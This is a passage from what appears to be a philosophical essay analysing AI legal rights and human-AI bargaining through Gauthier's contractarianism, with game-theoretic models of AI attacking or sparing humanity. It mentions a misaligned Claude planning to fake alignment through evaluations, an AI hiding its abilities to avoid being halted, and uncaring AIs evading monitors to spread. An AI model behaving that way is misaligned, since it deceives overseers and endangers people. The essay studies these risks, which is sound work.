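With $T$ at 5000, any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. Salib and Goldstein point out that if $T$ were 3999, no transfer would work, even though the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also doubt that people would keep their word. People lose every unit these rights give the AI, and if they expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they can still win.

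### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights from private law: to make contracts, own property, and sue people who damage them or their property. Corporations already have such rights. Under a contract, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Property rights would let it keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy it.

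They rely on many small sales, which a court can enforce, rather than on a single contract in which each side promises not to attack. No court could enforce that promise, because if the AI broke it and won, there might be no courts left. The gains from small sales can add up. In their example, each side gains 3 from every completed exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have had from a successful surprise attack.

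The calculation gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would, in general, only mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small enough. Discounting has the same effect as a chance that each exchange will be the last. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected total is 3000, and no number of further exchanges will raise it to 5000. With these numbers, trade beats attack only if the chance is below 6 in 10,000. An AI that expects its owner to replace it next year may discount later gains too heavily for trade to be the better choice.

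Even if trade is worth more than 5000 to each side, peace isn't guaranteed, because each side should trade if it expects the other to trade but attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore value the law partly as a signal of whether people intend to trade or attack.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is closer to Hobbes's than to Gauthier's, because it relies on courts and the prospect of future business. Two of Gauthier's constrained maximizers could leave each other alone and take 3000 each, if each could tell what the other was like. It may be very difficult to tell what an AI is like. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of Claude, which then planned to pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. If people can't tell such a system from an honest one, they have little reason to trust either without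 enforcement.

### Why this offers a weak system nothing

Salib and Goldstein say that their case for AI rights depends on what a system can do and how it responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious or can suffer. A powerful system that feels nothing would get all three rights. Their main argument gives people no reason to grant any of these rights to a system that suffers constantly but can't escape its owner's control, because that system poses no threat.

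They do suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. People could dominate weak systems and keep everything they produce, so sharing the gains would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that people mean to co-operate with stronger systems later. Suppose sharing lowers people's payoff by 200. In the game above, peaceful trade gives them at least 4000 more than mutual attack, so the signal is worth sending if it raises the chance of peace by at least five percentage points.

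The weak system would benefit from this, but only because of the effect on its successors. If later systems ignored how people had treated earlier ones, the reason would disappear. Salib and Goldstein also compare the least capable systems to children, who can usually cancel their contracts under the law, and would wait to grant a system rights until it can use them to its own advantage.

A designed servant also gains nothing from a contract if it wants only to serve Ada, because it has nothing to ask for in return. Contracts are useful to a misaligned AI because it wants something its owner doesn't, such as computing time for its own projects. If Ada fears that her servants may become strong enough to bargain, she can share the gains with them or make the next model weaker or more devoted. Her neighbours may insist on the weaker model, since they would also suffer if her servants rebelled.

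Salib and Goldstein recommend their approach even to people who are mainly worried about AI suffering. They argue that humans have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when those rights require sacrifice, and that factory farming is legal and common although many animals can suffer. AI systems with contracts and property could look after themselves, and they may know better than we do what is good for them. This is sensible political advice where a system has something to bargain with. But farm animals are still in factory farms largely because they have nothing to bargain with, and a weak AI system would be in the same position. Salib and Goldstein say they are considering only human safety, so they aren't claiming that people owe such a system nothing.

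### When people are the weaker side

"High-power" systems, at the other extreme, could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, and that legal rights would then give it no reason to hold back. According to the exclusion thesis, it would also owe us nothing. We would be like Hume's creatures, able to reason and to suffer but unable to make anyone feel our resentment.

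The case of AI sharpens the objection that Gauthier ties moral consideration too closely to power, because it shows that even useful beings can lose their protection. Suppose an AI could gain 110 by trading with a town and 130 by clearing the land for a power station. The AI does better without the townspeople, so Gauthier's theory gives it no reason to let them stay.

Gauthier's argument doesn't support the expectation that AI systems will become more considerate as they become more intelligent. Greater intelligence may make an agent better at working out fair terms, but it can also make the agent better at deceiving its partners and less dependent on them.

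In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model between people and AI to examine how long people could rely on being needed. In the model, an AI's "preferences" only summarize what it reliably does, so Mohseni assumes nothing about what AI systems feel.

The parties divide one unit of resources. People get a share $x$ and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is $1 - e^{-sx}$, where $s$ measures how productively they can use resources. Before AI, they had everything and $s$ was 1, so their payoff was $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63. AI raises $s$, so people can match that payoff with a share of only $1/s$. If $s$ is 4, they need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

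The AI's output depends on its resources and on its independence, $\theta$, which is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If people receive enough to go on working and maintaining what the AI needs, it is fully productive and makes $\kappa(1-x)$, where $\kappa$ is its capability. On its own, with all the resources, it makes $\kappa\theta$. An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore give up a share $x$ only if

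$$\kappa(1-x) > \kappa\theta, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1 - \theta.$$

Capability cancels out of the calculation, so the result depends on how much the AI still needs people. If it could produce 60 per cent as much without them, it would give them up to 40 per cent of the resources, which is more than the quarter they need. If it could produce 80 per cent as much, it would give them at most 20 per cent, so any bargain it accepted would leave them worse off than before.

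Even when a good bargain is possible, people may not get it. Mohseni compares how people do with how they did before AI, which is close to Gauthier's baseline of no interaction. But bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, which is the baseline James Buchanan preferred. Suppose people need only a tenth of the resources to keep working, and would lose half their former payoff if bargaining failed. As the AI's bargaining power grows, people's payoff falls towards 0.33, about half of what they had before. Gauthier's proviso would forbid this if it applied, but an AI that can get better terms by ignoring the proviso has no self-interested reason to accept it.

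### Threats, trade and the horse

People might also protect themselves by being able to do damage. Let $\gamma$ be the loss they could inflict if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Mohseni shows that an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if the share they need is less than $1 - \theta + \gamma$, where $1 - \theta$ is what they can withhold and $\gamma$ is the damage they can threaten.

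If the AI no longer needs people at all, $\theta$ is 1 and people can rely only on their threat to destroy output. In the example, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. If they can destroy 30 units, that is enough when the AI could produce 100, but not when it could produce 1,000, because 30 units is then only 3 per cent of its potential output.

Salib and Goldstein suggest strengthening this kind of threat, for instance with an emergency system to cripple the production of advanced computer chips. The system wouldn't have to work every time to make an attack risky. Mohseni agrees that people should preserve their ability to retaliate, but Mohseni's result shows that the damage they can threaten has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful.

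The two papers also differ over trade. Salib and Goldstein think AI could still gain from trading with people long after it surpasses them at every task. They compare an AI to a lawyer who earns 1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying a slower accountant 300, because doing it herself would cost her 500 in lost fees. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy, which people also need to stay alive, may do better to take the energy and let them starve.

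Mohseni replies that people can add something to the AI's output without adding enough to cover the share they need. It also matters who controls what they add, because if the AI can get the same help from several groups of people, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

The papers partly address different questions. Salib and Goldstein ask whether both sides would do better to trade than to fight, while Mohseni asks whether the resulting peace, which could be on terrible terms, would leave people better off than before AI.

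Gauthier's horse is a useful comparison. People fed and housed horses while they needed the animals' strength. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Mohseni assumes without proving that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI can produce. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing. An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had before. Mohseni accepts this, but points out that even an AI that isn't hostile could make people worse off if it competes with them for land, energy and materials and can outbid them.

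### What would protect people instead

In the model, people without leverage are safe only if the AI cares how they fare. The AI gives weight $\alpha$ to their payoff and $1 - \alpha$ to its own output. If it doesn't need them and they can't hurt it, leaving them the share $x_h$ that they need costs it $\kappa x_h$ in output and secures them their former payoff $b_H$. It will do this willingly only if

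$$\alpha \ge \frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}.$$

With $x_h$ at a quarter and $b_H$ at 0.63, the minimum rises quickly as the AI becomes more capable:

| Capability $\kappa$ | Least weight the AI must give to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The numbers depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which means that the more capable an AI is, the more it gains from another unit of resources relative to what people would gain. If people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the share they need would shrink and the minimum in the table would stay at 0.28. Since that is still above zero, an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to spare them anything.

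Care is also hard to sustain in a population of competing systems. Suppose caring systems leave a quarter of their resources to people, uncaring ones keep everything, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. Mohseni shows that the uncaring ones will spread unless their expected penalty is at least a quarter of their resources. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 40 per cent of what they have, the expected penalty is 20 per cent, so the uncaring systems take over.

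Like Ada's servants, people facing a much stronger AI would therefore depend on someone powerful happening to care about them.

A contractarian can reply that people have leverage now, whereas the servants never had any. Ada still owed Ben something after she drugged him, because rational bargainers would want their terms to survive such an attack. People could likewise make an agreement with AI systems while people can still shut them down, and an AI system that was a constrained maximizer would keep the agreement after people had lost that power. Both sides could gain from such an agreement. Mohseni shows that people may halt the development of AI, even when continuing could benefit both sides, if the AI can't credibly promise them good terms later.

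This is probably Gauthier's best answer, but people would have to be able to tell that the AI was a constrained maximizer. Mohseni argues that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even one that cares about them may have a reason to hide its abilities. An enforcement mechanism would have to work against a party that might later outwit it. By then, the system that made the promise may also have been replaced by a more powerful successor, which could say that it never agreed to anything.

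Ada could once happily endorse the rule "use powerless beings as you like" because she knew she would never be one. The prospect of stronger AI makes her less sure. But this gives her a selfish reason to treat her servants well only if doing so makes later systems more likely to spare her. Suppose treating her 1,000 servants decently costs her 10 each, and being spared is worth 1,000,000 to her. Decent treatment is then in her interest if it improves her chances by more than one percentage point. It might do so if later systems learn how to treat the weak by observing how people do it, but nobody knows whether they will. If it doesn't improve her chances, then under the exclusion thesis Ada still has no reason to treat her servants better, and no grounds for complaint if a stronger system treats her the same way.
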